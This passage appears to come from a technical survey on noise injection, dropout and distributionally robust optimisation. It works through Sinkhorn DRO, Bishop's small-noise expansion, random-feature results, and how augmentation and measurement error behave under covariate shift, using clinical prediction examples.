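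Linear regression with squared loss has a formula for the whole range. With Gaussian noise and half-squared cost, the Sinkhorn worst-case loss is

$$\inf_{\lambda>2\|\beta\|^2}\ \Big\{\lambda\bar\rho+L(\beta)\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-2\|\beta\|^2}-\frac{\lambda\eta}{2}\log\Big(1-\frac{2\|\beta\|^2}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $L(\beta)$ is again the training loss. Setting $\bar\rho=0$ sends $\lambda$ to infinity and leaves the ridge objective $L(\beta)+\eta\|\beta\|^2$. Setting $\eta=0$ removes the last term, and what remains is the square-root formula for the unconstrained adversary. The table below uses $L(\beta)=1$, $\|\beta\|=1$ and, for the Sinkhorn column, noise variance $\eta=0.04$.

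| Radius $\bar\rho$ | Divergence allowance $\bar\rho/\eta$ | Sinkhorn worst case | Wasserstein worst case, same radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

An allowance of 0.005 doubles the damage from 0.04 to 0.08. This allowance equals the divergence between two Gaussians whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is 0.02 here. The adversary uses nearly all of it to shift each reading in proportion to the patient's residual. In the last section, a bias of this size was enough to undermine the ridge guarantee, and the Sinkhorn ball includes the same kind of error whenever $\bar\rho$ is positive.

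Wang and colleagues conclude that Sinkhorn DRO is less conservative than Wasserstein DRO. In this table, Sinkhorn DRO is more conservative at equal radii, because its adversary adds random noise on top of the targeted shift. In practice, modellers tune the radius and the entropy weight on data, and Sinkhorn DRO may well be less conservative after tuning.

### The price in computation

Noise injection is cheap because one noise draw per patient gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The logarithm in the Sinkhorn dual destroys this property. With $m$ draws $z_1,\dots,z_m$ for a patient, the natural estimate is

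$$T\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m e^{\ell_i(z_k)/T}\Big),$$

which is too low on average. With one draw, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving $\ell_i(z_1)$. A modeller who uses a single draw per step is therefore doing plain noise injection, whatever the temperature. In the worked example the estimate averages 0 with one draw and 0.21 with two, against a true value of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues reduce the bias by combining many estimates from a few draws each with occasional corrections from many draws. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the number of draws needed to get within $\delta$ of the optimum then grows roughly as $\delta^{-2}$, about the rate for ordinary training, compared with $\delta^{-3}$ for the simple estimate. Neither number depends on the number of patients. The modeller must also search for the multiplier or tune it by cross-validation. The analysis assumes that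 the loss is bounded and convex in the parameters, which excludes squared error on unbounded data and most neural networks. *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and Lu, 2025) allows nonconvex and possibly unbounded losses, and the amount of computation it requires depends on neither the sample size nor the number of parameters.

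Another approach is to sample from the tilted noise directly. At a fixed price, the gradient of the log-mean-exponential with respect to the model's parameters is simply the average gradient of the loss under $G_i$, so exact draws from $G_i$ would give unbiased updates. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, produces approximate draws with Langevin dynamics, a random walk that repeats the step

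$$z\ \leftarrow\ z+a\Big[\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla\ell_i(z)-(z-x_i)\Big]+\sqrt{2a\eta}\;\zeta,$$

where $a$ is a small step size and $\zeta$ is standard Gaussian noise. The step pushes the covariates towards higher loss, pulls them back towards their recorded values and adds a random disturbance. Without the disturbance it is the gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues' adversarial training. Without the push towards higher loss, the walk settles into the Gaussian noise of plain noise injection.

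Wang's basic algorithm runs a long walk before each model update. It takes on the order of $\varrho^{-6}$ evaluations of the loss gradient to reduce the gradient of the objective to size $\varrho$. A second version keeps a set of sampled points for each patient and, at each update, moves the points of a few patients by one step. This reduces the number of evaluations to the order of $\varrho^{-4}$, but the proof assumes infinitely many sampled points.

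Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, arrived independently at the same random walk. They also proposed a variant that removes points in low-loss regions and duplicates points in high-loss ones, which helps the sample escape local peaks. Wang reports a flaw in their convergence analysis, in which an error term does not vanish when the step size is constant.

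Neither sampling method requires the uphill problem to have a single peak. Wang instead assumes that the tilted noise satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which makes the random walk converge at a rate set by a constant. Xu and Zhu caution that this constant is problematic in high dimensions. The entropy term therefore removes the formal obstacle that Sinha and colleagues faced, but finding several separate peaks of a neural network's loss may still take a very long time. In one new application of the method, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) uses a log-mean-exponential under Gaussian noise to train models that reconstruct signals from indirect measurements.

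### Data that are already noisy

So far the modeller has added the noise to clean data. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (Hsieh and Gan, 2025) studies data that arrive with noise of a known distribution, as when an agency perturbs records to protect privacy. The decision has to perform well on the clean population, which nobody observes. The ambiguity set contains every clean population that, after the known noise is added, lies within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the noisy sample.

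This formulation maximises a concave utility instead of minimising a loss. The main comparison is with an ordinary Wasserstein model that uses the same radius but treats the noisy data as clean. If the noise has mean zero and both models allow the same range of values, accounting for the noise gives a guaranteed utility that is at least as high. Each candidate for the clean population, once noise is added, lies in the ordinary model's Wasserstein ball. By Jensen's inequality, adding mean-zero noise cannot raise expected utility, so each candidate is at least as favourable as its noisy version in that ball. If the noise has a bias of up to $b$, the guarantee weakens by at most $b$ times the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint in the ordinary problem.

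The "blessing" in the title thus refers to a comparison of two ways to analyse the same noisy data. The theorem does not show that noisy data are better than clean data, or that a modeller should add noise. A higher guaranteed value can also be vacuous, because the ambiguity set may be empty. Suppose the sample is a single reading of 3 and the noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. Whatever the clean population is, its noisy version is at an average distance of at least 1 from the reading, so the ambiguity set is empty for any radius below 1.

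Suppose a model is fitted at one hospital to readings with mean-zero noise, then used at another with otherwise identical patients and exact readings. If the loss is convex in the covariates, Jensen's inequality implies that any upper bound on the model's expected loss at the first hospital also holds at the second. The bound does not guarantee good calibration, which was poor when Luijken and colleagues switched from noisy to exact readings.

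Under conditions that make the noise distribution invertible, Hsieh and Gan's solution converges to the best decision for the clean population as the amount of data grows and the radius shrinks suitably. Applying their method to deliberately injected noise would therefore undo the injection in the limit, which is the opposite of what noise injection is meant to do.

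## Neural networks: what remains of the theorems

The theorems for dropout noise and for additive noise both concern models in which the prediction depends on one weighted sum. The sum moves in a straight line as the covariates move, so a loss that is convex in the sum is also convex in the perturbation. This convexity is what puts the dropout worst case at the ends of the noise's range and keeps mean-zero noise from lowering the expected loss. In a neural network the prediction bends as the covariates move, and even squared error need not be convex in the perturbation. (Convexity in the model's parameters is a separate matter, and the theorems do not require it.)

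### A curve that breaks the bound

The model $f(x)=x^2$ is enough to show the failure. Take a patient with $x=0$ and $y=1$, for whom the squared loss is 1, and add Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma=0.5$. The expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\xi^2)^2\big]=1-2\sigma^2+3\sigma^4=1-0.5+0.1875=0.6875.$$

The noise lowers the loss because the prediction was too low and a small error in either direction raises it. The loss on exact readings is higher, so the noise-injected loss is not an upper bound.

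The worst noise also depends on the model. Suppose errors must lie between $-1$ and $1$ and average to zero. For $f(x)=x^2$, the worst case is no noise. For $f(x)=-x^2$, the loss on the same patient is $(1+\xi^2)^2$, and the worst noise is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Training on a fixed noise distribution therefore cannot replace the min-max problem over a class that contains both functions.

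In linear regression, only the variance of additive noise matters, but in a nonlinear model the shape of the noise distribution matters too, as the expected losses for this patient show.

| Mean-zero noise | Variance | $f(x)=x$ | $f(x)=x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $0.5$ or $-0.5$, equally likely | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| $4$ or $-4$ in one recording in 64, otherwise exact | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4.50 |

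Making the misreadings rarer and larger, at the same variance, raises the last number without limit.

*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) suggests that Gaussian noise is the best kind to add to a network's activations because it is the worst case in a game whose payoff is mutual information. Mutual information measures how much a noisy signal reveals about the original, and noise that minimizes it does not necessarily maximize the loss. In the table, results are better with Gaussian noise than with no noise.

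### The small-noise expansion

When the noise is small, one can still work out what noise injection minimises. Let $r=y-f(x)$ be the residual, let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, and let the noise have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each covariate, independently. To second order,

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi^{\top}\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\xi.$$

Subtracting this from $y$, squaring and keeping terms up to second order gives

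$$r^2-2r\,\xi^{\top}\nabla f+(\xi^{\top}\nabla f)^2-r\,\xi^{\top}H\xi.$$

The term linear in $\xi$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x+\xi))^2\big]\approx(y-f)^2+\sigma^2\big(\|\nabla f\|^2-(y-f)\,\Delta f\big).$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each covariate. (In earlier sections $\Delta$ was a perturbation.) For a linear model, $\Delta f=0$ and $\nabla f=\beta$, so the formula gives the exact ridge result.

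In the example the gradient is 0, the Laplacian is 2 and the residual is 1, so the predicted change in the loss is $-2\sigma^2$. At $\sigma=0.5$ the predicted loss is 0.5 and the exact loss is 0.6875, because the expansion omits $3\sigma^4$. At $\sigma=0.1$ the predicted loss is 0.98 and the exact loss is 0.9803.

The second term is awkward. It can be negative without limit, so a network trained directly on the expansion could keep lowering its objective by bending more sharply wherever it predicts too low. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argued that one can drop it. (His printed version of the expansion, which he credits to earlier work by Webb, has an extra factor of ½ on this term. That would predict 0.99 at $\sigma=0.1$.)

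### Bishop's argument

Bishop works with a large population instead of a finite sample. Write $\bar y(x)$ for the average outcome among patients with covariates $x$. Averaged over outcomes, the second term becomes

$$-\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar y(X)-f(X))\,\Delta f(X)\big].$$

Without noise, the best predictor under squared loss is $\bar y$ itself. With small noise the best predictor differs from $\bar y$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. At the minimum, then, the second term is of order $\sigma^4$, and Bishop discards it. What remains is

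$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(X)\|^2,$$

ordinary training with a Tikhonov penalty on the slope of the prediction. Individual residuals may be large, provided they average to nearly zero at each value of the covariates.

This requires noise that is small compared with the distances over which $f$ bends, enough data to average over the outcomes at given covariates, a model flexible enough to represent $\bar y$, and training that finds the best fit. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) instead drops the term when the network interpolates the training data, so that each residual is close to zero. Neither set of conditions holds in the curve example, where the residual is 1.

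Even when Bishop's conditions hold, his argument does not prove his conclusion that the same function minimises the objective with or without the second term. A term can be negligible in value at the minimum and still have a slope there, which moves the minimum. Suppose the outcome is exactly $x^2$ and the patients' readings are spread evenly over a long range. The best predictor from a noisy reading $z$ is the average of $(z-\xi)^2$, which is $z^2+\sigma^2$. Away from the ends of the range, the minimiser of the penalised loss solves $f-\sigma^2f''=x^2$, which gives $x^2+2\sigma^2$. The penalty therefore shifts the predictions twice as far as the noise does. Keeping the second term gives the correct shift to order $\sigma^2$.

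The conclusion is safer for networks that can interpolate the training data in many ways. These fits all have zero training loss, so small noise favours the ones with the gentlest slopes at the training points, as long as their curvature stays moderate.

Under log-likelihood loss for a yes-or-no outcome the expansion has a similar form. If $a(x)$ is the network's output before the logistic function and $p$ the predicted risk, small noise adds about

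$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(p(1-p)\,\|\nabla a\|^2-(y-p)\,\Delta a\Big)$$

to the loss. In logistic regression $a$ is linear and the second part vanishes for every patient. In a network, one needs Bishop's argument again to remove it, and the same reservation applies.

### Why a slope penalty is not a guarantee

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its slope at the training points determines how much harm an error of any size can do. This is why the ridge penalty is both a smoothness penalty and a worst-case loss. A network's slope at the training points determines only the effect of very small errors. For example, the curve $x^2$ has slope zero at $x=0$, so the penalty there is zero, but if the label is 1, misreading the input as 4 raises the squared loss from 1 to 225. The penalty would also be zero for a network that could be flat around every training point and jump in between.

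Turning slopes into a guarantee would require the steepest slope anywhere, which is the Lipschitz constant. As the last section noted, the known bounds on this constant are enormous for standard networks.

Recent work on deep networks has mostly extended the local analysis. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) expands the loss for impulse noise, which corrupts randomly chosen pixels of an image. It interprets the first-order term as penalizing the network's first derivatives and the second-order term as penalizing sharpness, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. But impulse noise can change a pixel's value by much of its range, and a Taylor expansion around the clean image is least reliable for changes that large. The paper claims only that the penalty "ideally" leads to flatter solutions.

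*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) studies instead how Gaussian input noise affects the gradients that train a network. Noise of variance $\tau^2$ adds $\tau^2I$ to the input covariance, and this changes which of the gradient's dominant components stand out. In one experiment, noise of variance 0.25 restored a suppressed component and weakened another. Such results help explain what a network learns under noise, but they do not bound its loss in a second population.

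### Random features and many noisy copies

More precise results exist for networks whose hidden layer is random and never trained. In such a random-feature model, the prediction is $w^{\top}s(F^{\top}x)$, where $F$ is a fixed matrix of random weights, $s$ is an activation function applied to each hidden unit, and $w$ holds the trained output weights. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, fit $w$ by squared loss with a ridge penalty of weight $\lambda$, using $m$ noisy copies of each patient's covariates. The covariates and the noise are independent Gaussian vectors, and the outcome depends on the covariates through one weighted sum.

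Part of their result is plain algebra. The prediction is linear in $w$, so averaging over infinitely many copies gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\big(y-w^{\top}s(F^{\top}(x+\xi))\big)^2\Big]=\big(y-w^{\top}\bar s(x)\big)^2+w^{\top}C(x)\,w,$$

where $\bar s(x)$ is the average output of the hidden units over the noise and $C(x)$ is their covariance. The noise smooths the activation function and penalises output weights on units that react strongly to it. But $C(x)$ differs from patient to patient. Dhifallah and Lu's contribution is to replace it, in the limit of a large model and a large sample, with a single explicit matrix. The training problem becomes

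$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-w^{\top}\hat s(F^{\top}x_i)\big)^2+w^{\top}Rw+\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad R=a^2F^{\top}F+b^2I.$$

This is a weighted ridge penalty. To define its constants, let $z$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let $u_1=z+\sigma v_1$ and $u_2=z+\sigma v_2$ be two noisy copies of $z$. Then

$$a=\mathbb{E}[v_1s(u_1)],\qquad b^2=\mathbb{E}[s(u_1)^2]-\mathbb{E}[s(u_1)s(u_2)]-a^2.$$

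The constant $a$ measures the linear part of a unit's response to noise, and $b$ measures the rest. The new activation $\hat s$ only has to match three moments, and averaging the original activation over the noise gives one that does. With a linear activation, $a=\sigma$ and $b=0$, so the penalty is $\sigma^2\|Fw\|^2$, the ordinary ridge penalty on the model's effective coefficients $Fw$. With the sign function and $\sigma=1$, $a^2=0.318$ and $b^2=0.348$. If the columns of $F$ have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, about half of the penalty then comes from the nonlinear part.

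In the theorem, the numbers of patients, covariates and hidden units first grow together in fixed proportions while $m$ stays fixed, and then $m$ grows. The theorem therefore describes training with many copies of each patient, but far fewer than the number of patients. In a simulation with 700 covariates, the sign activation and $\sigma=1$, 180 copies per patient were enough for the noise-trained model to perform about as well as the limiting formula predicts.

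The finite-$m$ theory also predicts where the test error peaks. Without noise, the error peaks when there are as many hidden units as patients, which is just enough to fit the training data exactly. With $m$ noisy copies of each patient's data, the error peaks at $m$ times as many hidden units.

These limits depend on the correlated Gaussian equivalence conjecture, which Dhifallah and Lu assume in both main theorems. Under this conjecture, in large models, one can replace the outputs of the hidden units on several noisy copies of the same patient with linear functions of the covariates and the noise plus independent Gaussian terms, without changing the training or test error. When they wrote, a proof existed only for the case without noise, with Gaussian $F$ and an activation whose first three derivatives are bounded, which excludes the sign function. For noisy copies, they offer an intuitive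 argument and simulations that agree closely with the predictions.

Even without noisy copies, the equivalence can fail for structured data, according to *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance* (2024). The paper notes that the proofs behind precise error predictions cover rotationally invariant data, meaning data with no preferred direction. Hospital covariates such as weight and blood pressure are correlated, so they have preferred directions.

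Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence* (2025) develops tools for augmented copies that depend on one another. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) studies random-feature regression with data augmentation beyond Gaussian noise.

Dhifallah and Lu test their models on clean data from the training population, so their theorem describes regularisation and does not cover shifted populations. It also does not imply a min-max guarantee. The curve $x^2$ is a model of this kind, with one hidden unit and a squaring activation, and its loss was lower with injected noise than on exact readings.

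### Dropout on the hidden units

The dropout theorem does survive in one part of a network. Blanchet and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$\Omega(x)=\beta^{\top}H(x),\qquad H_k(x)=h(w_k^{\top}x),$$

whose output $\Omega(x)$ takes the place of the weighted sum in a generalised linear model. Nature may now multiply each covariate by a random factor and each hidden unit by another, all independent and within the same limits as before.

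For any fixed weights $w_k$ and any fixed noise on the covariates, the outputs of the hidden units are fixed numbers, and the last layer is a generalised linear model with those numbers as its covariates. The loss is convex in each hidden unit's factor, so the earlier theorem applies. Dropout noise on the hidden units is therefore the worst case for every $\beta$ and every set of $w_k$, whatever the noise on the covariates. The same reasoning holds for the last hidden layer of a deeper network.

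This is an exact result for a method in common use, but it covers errors in hidden units, which are computed rather than measured. If the second hospital's blood pressure monitor is inaccurate, every unit that uses blood pressure changes at once, so the errors in those units are not independent. The errors also pass through the curve $h$, so they generally do not average to zero.

A modeller can fix the earlier layers, for instance by taking them from a network trained elsewhere, and fit only $\beta$. The hidden units are then a fixed list of features, so the ambiguity set is the same for every candidate $\beta$. To apply the guarantee to a second hospital, one must assume that its data, after passing through those layers, look like the training features multiplied by independent factors with mean 1.

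If training also changes the earlier layers, the set of perturbed features changes with them, and training can lower the dropout penalty by spreading a reading's contribution across many hidden units. Suppose one reading contributes 2 to the prediction through 100 identical hidden units, each contributing 0.02. Dropout on the units with $\delta=0.2$ adds only $0.25\times100\times0.02^2=0.01$ to the squared loss, as with duplicated covariates. If the units respond linearly and without an offset, dropout on the reading adds $0.25\times2^2=1$.

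### Noise on the inputs of a network

Blanchet and colleagues report that they found no general result for noise on the covariates, but they give a heuristic argument for a Gaussian output layer. If nearly all of each factor's distribution lies close to 1, one can replace each hidden unit with its tangent. The prediction is then linear in the factors, and dropout noise is again the worst case. They note that dropout noise with $\delta$ very close to zero meets this condition, because almost every factor is then close to 1.

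The tangent may be useless for the rare deletions, each of which moves a factor from 1 to 0. These deletions account for a share $1-\delta$ of the noise's variance. With $\delta=0.01$, the approximation is good for 99% of the draws, but the other 1% produce 99% of the variance. The tangent also omits the product of residual and curvature, which for small errors is of the same order as the term it keeps.

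Dropout noise on the inputs is not the worst case for every network, as a shifted version of the earlier curve shows. Let $f(x)=(x-1)^2$, with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The loss on the exact reading is 1. With deletion probability $\delta=0.2$, a deleted reading gives a prediction of 1 and no loss, and a surviving reading becomes 1.25 and gives a loss of 0.88. The expected loss is 0.70, which is lower than the loss without noise. Networks with one hidden layer can approximate this curve arbitrarily closely, so dropout noise also lowers the expected loss for some of them.

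Despite the counterexample, noise training still solves the min-max problem if the noise is worst for the fitted model, even if it is not worst for other models, as the first section showed. One could look for architectures, or conditions on the data, under which training ends at a network that meets this condition. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) studies training under a related noise, which multiplies the inputs by Gaussian factors with mean 1, but its subject is whether training converges. This noise is also outside the dropout family, because Gaussian factors have no upper limit and can be negative.

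## Data augmentation and covariate shift: which populations the noise stands for

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, each with its original label. The usual explanation is that this enlarges the sample, but one can also describe it as ordinary training on a different population. Unlike the min-max theorems, this second description is correct for every model, including the neural networks of the last section.

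### The blurred population

Suppose patients come from a population with density $p(x,y)$, and the noise $\xi$ has density $\varphi$ and is independent of the data. The recorded covariates $Z=X+\xi$ and the outcome then have the joint density

$$p^{*}(z,y)=\int p(x,y)\,\varphi(z-x)\,dx.$$

The population $p^{*}$ is the original population convolved with the noise, separately for each value of the outcome. A model's expected loss on noisy copies equals its expected loss over $p^{*}$, so minimising one minimises the other. Convolving a training sample with the noise in this way replaces each patient with a distribution of readings that all keep that patient's outcome.

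By itself, this identity justifies the trained model only for $p^{*}$. When a min-max theorem holds, as it does for linear regression with squared loss, the model's loss on $p^{*}$ is also an upper bound on its loss in every less blurred population.

In practice the modeller has only $M$ noisy copies of each of $N$ patients. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk*, point out that these are not $MN$ independent examples, although their average loss is still an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over $p^{*}$. For a fixed model, the variance of that estimate is

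$$\frac1N\Big(\mathrm{Var}\big[m(X,Y)\big]+\frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(X,Y)\big]\Big),$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of a patient's loss over the noise. Extra copies reduce only the term with $v$. Yang and colleagues bound the variance of a closely related estimate by a constant divided by $NM$, but their calculation treats the patients as given and counts only the randomness of the noise.

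Suppose, for example, that $Y=X+e$, where $X$ and $e$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1, and that the noise has variance 0.5. The best prediction in the blurred population is then $\tfrac23Z$, and the variance of its estimated loss is $(2.47+1.09/M)/N$ with $M$ copies of each of $N$ patients. Estimating the loss from unlimited copies of 100 patients is therefore about as precise as estimating it from single copies of 144 patients.

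### Splitting the augmented loss

Yang and colleagues also split the augmented loss into two parts. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to label $y$, and let $X'$ be the perturbed input. Under cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(Y\mid X')\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{q(Y\mid X)}{q(Y\mid X')}\Big].$$

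They call the last term the gap and interpret it as consistency regularisation, which penalises predictions that change when the input is perturbed. The proof adds and subtracts the loss on clean data, so the same split exists for any loss with finite expectations. In linear regression with squared loss, the gap is the ridge penalty $\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$. But the gap is not always a penalty, because it can be negative. For the patient and the curve $x^2$ in the last section, Gaussian noise lowered the loss from 1 to 0.69, a gap of $-0.31$.

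The derivation assumes that the perturbation is independent of the outcome given the original input. Injected noise has this property by design, but real measurement errors may not. Luijken and colleagues give the example of physicians who know which predictors a model uses and measure them more carefully in patients they suspect of having the disease. In one of their simulations, only the second site took less precise readings from patients with the outcome, which lowered the calibration slope to 0.55.

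Yang and colleagues argue that early in training the gap interferes with learning the most informative features, and they propose multiplying it by a weight $\lambda<1$. Rearranging the weighted objective gives

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{clean loss}+\lambda\times\text{augmented loss}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the value used in the image experiments, the model trains on a population in which half the inputs are unperturbed. In linear regression this halves the ridge penalty, just as halving the noise variance would.

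Their framework makes the stronger assumption that each image alone determines its one true class and that the perturbation never changes this class. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight grain is added. If the assumption holds, the label depends on the perturbed image in the same way as on the original, so augmentation produces a pure covariate shift.

Gaussian noise cannot satisfy this assumption exactly, because it is unbounded and a few draws will cross the boundary between classes. Rejecting those draws would preserve the labels, but the remaining noise near a boundary would point away from the boundary on average, which violates the martingale constraint. For hospital outcomes the assumption fails completely, since patients with the same blood pressure can have different outcomes.

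### Why the recorded value predicts less

When the covariates do not determine the outcome, adding noise to them generally changes the distribution of $Y$ given the recorded value. That distribution becomes

$$p^{*}(y\mid z)=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid z)\,dx,$$

an average of the original distributions over the exact values that could lie behind the reading $z$. In the running example, the exact value behind a reading of 3 is on average only 2, because values near zero are more common than values far from it. The expected outcome is therefore 2 instead of 3.

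The same calculation at every reading gives a line with slope $2/3$. For any distribution of $X$ with finite variance, the least-squares slope on the noisy covariate is

$$\beta_Z=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\sigma^2}\,\beta_X,$$

a formula that *Reflection on modern methods* states for normally distributed errors. Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, calls the fraction the reliability ratio. In his example, a regression of insulin sensitivity on fasting insulin gives a slope of $-0.43$. Measuring fasting insulin twice in 2% of the participants allows a correction to $-0.57$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.78$ to $-0.36$.

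Epidemiologists correct the slope because they want the effect of a person's long-term average level. But a doctor entering a single insulin reading into a prediction formula needs the uncorrected slope, provided the readings are as noisy as those in the study. Noise injection likewise shrinks the slope in advance because the inputs at prediction time will be noisy.

In logistic regression the reliability ratio is only an approximation. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports that the approximation works when the measurement error is small or the effect is small to moderate. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* warns that with several noisy covariates, a coefficient can move in either direction. For example, if two covariates have variance 1, correlation 0.5,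 and coefficients 1 and 0, adding noise of variance 0.5 to both changes the coefficients to 0.625 and 0.125. The irrelevant covariate gains weight because it now helps to reconstruct the relevant one.

### Two shifts with the same readings

The table gives mean squared errors for the running example. The slope of 1 comes from ordinary training on a large sample, and the slope of $2/3$ from training with noise of variance 0.5.

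| Second population | Variance of the readings | Slope 1 | Slope 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training population | 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Readings carry noise of variance 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Patients differ more, readings exact | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Patients differ much more, readings exact | 4 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

Under measurement-error shift, the smaller slope reduces the error from 1.50 to 1.33. Under covariate shift, the slope of 1 is still correct because $Y$ given $X$ has not changed, and shrinking it to $\tfrac23$ adds $(1-\tfrac23)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$ to the error. When $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ rises to 4, the error is 1.44, which exceeds the guaranteed 1.33. This does not contradict the theorem, because this population is outside the ambiguity set.

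The two populations with variance 1.5 have the same distribution of readings, so a modeller who has readings from the second hospital but no outcomes cannot tell which population they came from or which slope to use. A sample of outcomes would help, because adding noise to the readings leaves the variance of the outcome at 2 and its covariance with the readings at 1, whereas the more varied patients have an outcome variance of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5.

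The outcomes differ because blood pressures in the more varied group of patients changed before the outcome occurred. The next section covers this kind of shift.

### When noise still helps under covariate shift

Given unlimited data and a model that can represent the true relationship, noise has no advantage under covariate shift. It can help when either condition fails.

Suppose the relationship is curved and the model is a straight line through zero. The training readings are 1 and $-1$, with average outcomes 1 and $-1$, and the second hospital's readings are 3 and $-3$. At a reading of 3, ordinary training predicts 3 and noise training predicts 2, so noise helps only if the effect levels off beyond the training readings. If it does, and the average outcome at 3 is 1.5, noise reduces the error from 1.5 to 0.5. If the effect steepens and the average outcome is 5, noise increases the error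 from 2 to 3.

With few data, noise helps by making the coefficients less variable. Take $n$ patients whose covariates are uncorrelated in the sample and have mean square 1, and let the outcome have residual variance 1. Ordinary least squares estimates a coefficient $\beta$ with an expected squared error of $1/n$. Noise of variance 0.5 multiplies the estimate by $2/3$, which changes the expected squared error to

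$$\frac{\beta^2}{9}+\frac{4}{9n}.$$

Noise helps when $n<5/\beta^2$. For a coefficient of 1, that means fewer than five patients, and for a coefficient of 0.1, fewer than 500. Noise always helps for a covariate with no effect. If the second hospital's patients vary more in one covariate, the loss from the error in its coefficient grows in the same proportion for both methods, so the comparison does not change.

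A harder case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, propose noise as a partial remedy for shortcuts in small medical imaging datasets. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* reports that Gaussian noise makes attention-based networks less likely to pick up large-scale spurious features, based on maps of the image regions that models rely on.

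Linear regression suggests that such a benefit depends on the feature. Noise of variance 0.5 multiplies the coefficient of an uncorrelated covariate by 0.17 if the covariate has variance 0.1, and by 0.89 if it has variance 4. It therefore shrinks the coefficients of low-variance features much more than those of high-variance features, whether or not they are shortcuts. In the earlier example with two correlated covariates, noise even gave weight to a covariate that had none. A shortcut correlated with a real cause could gain weight in the same way.

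### Reweighting patients instead of moving their readings

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, address covariate shift directly. They seek a model that does well on every subpopulation making up at least a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the training population, where nature chooses the subpopulation by covariates alone. The distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays fixed. If $r_\theta(x)$ is the expected loss of patients with covariates $x$, the worst-case loss is

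$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(X)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. For continuous covariates this is essentially the average of $r_\theta$ over the hardest fraction $\alpha_0$ of patients.

In the running example, a slope of 1 gives an expected loss of 1 at every $x$, so the worst subpopulation also has a loss of 1. With a slope of $2/3$, the loss for the tenth of patients farthest from the average is 1.49. This method therefore keeps the slope at 1, and it gives no protection against noisy readings, which raise the loss to 1.50.

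Even for covariate shift, the ambiguity set includes only populations in which the density of each covariate value is at most $1/\alpha_0$ times its original density. The set includes a population whose variance falls from 1 to 0.25, but not the one whose variance rises to 4, because the ratio of the new density to the original grows without bound at extreme values.

Duchi and colleagues write that Wasserstein balls with fixed outcomes also describe shifts in the distribution of the covariates. But moving the covariates while keeping the outcomes fixed generally changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ as well as that of the covariates.

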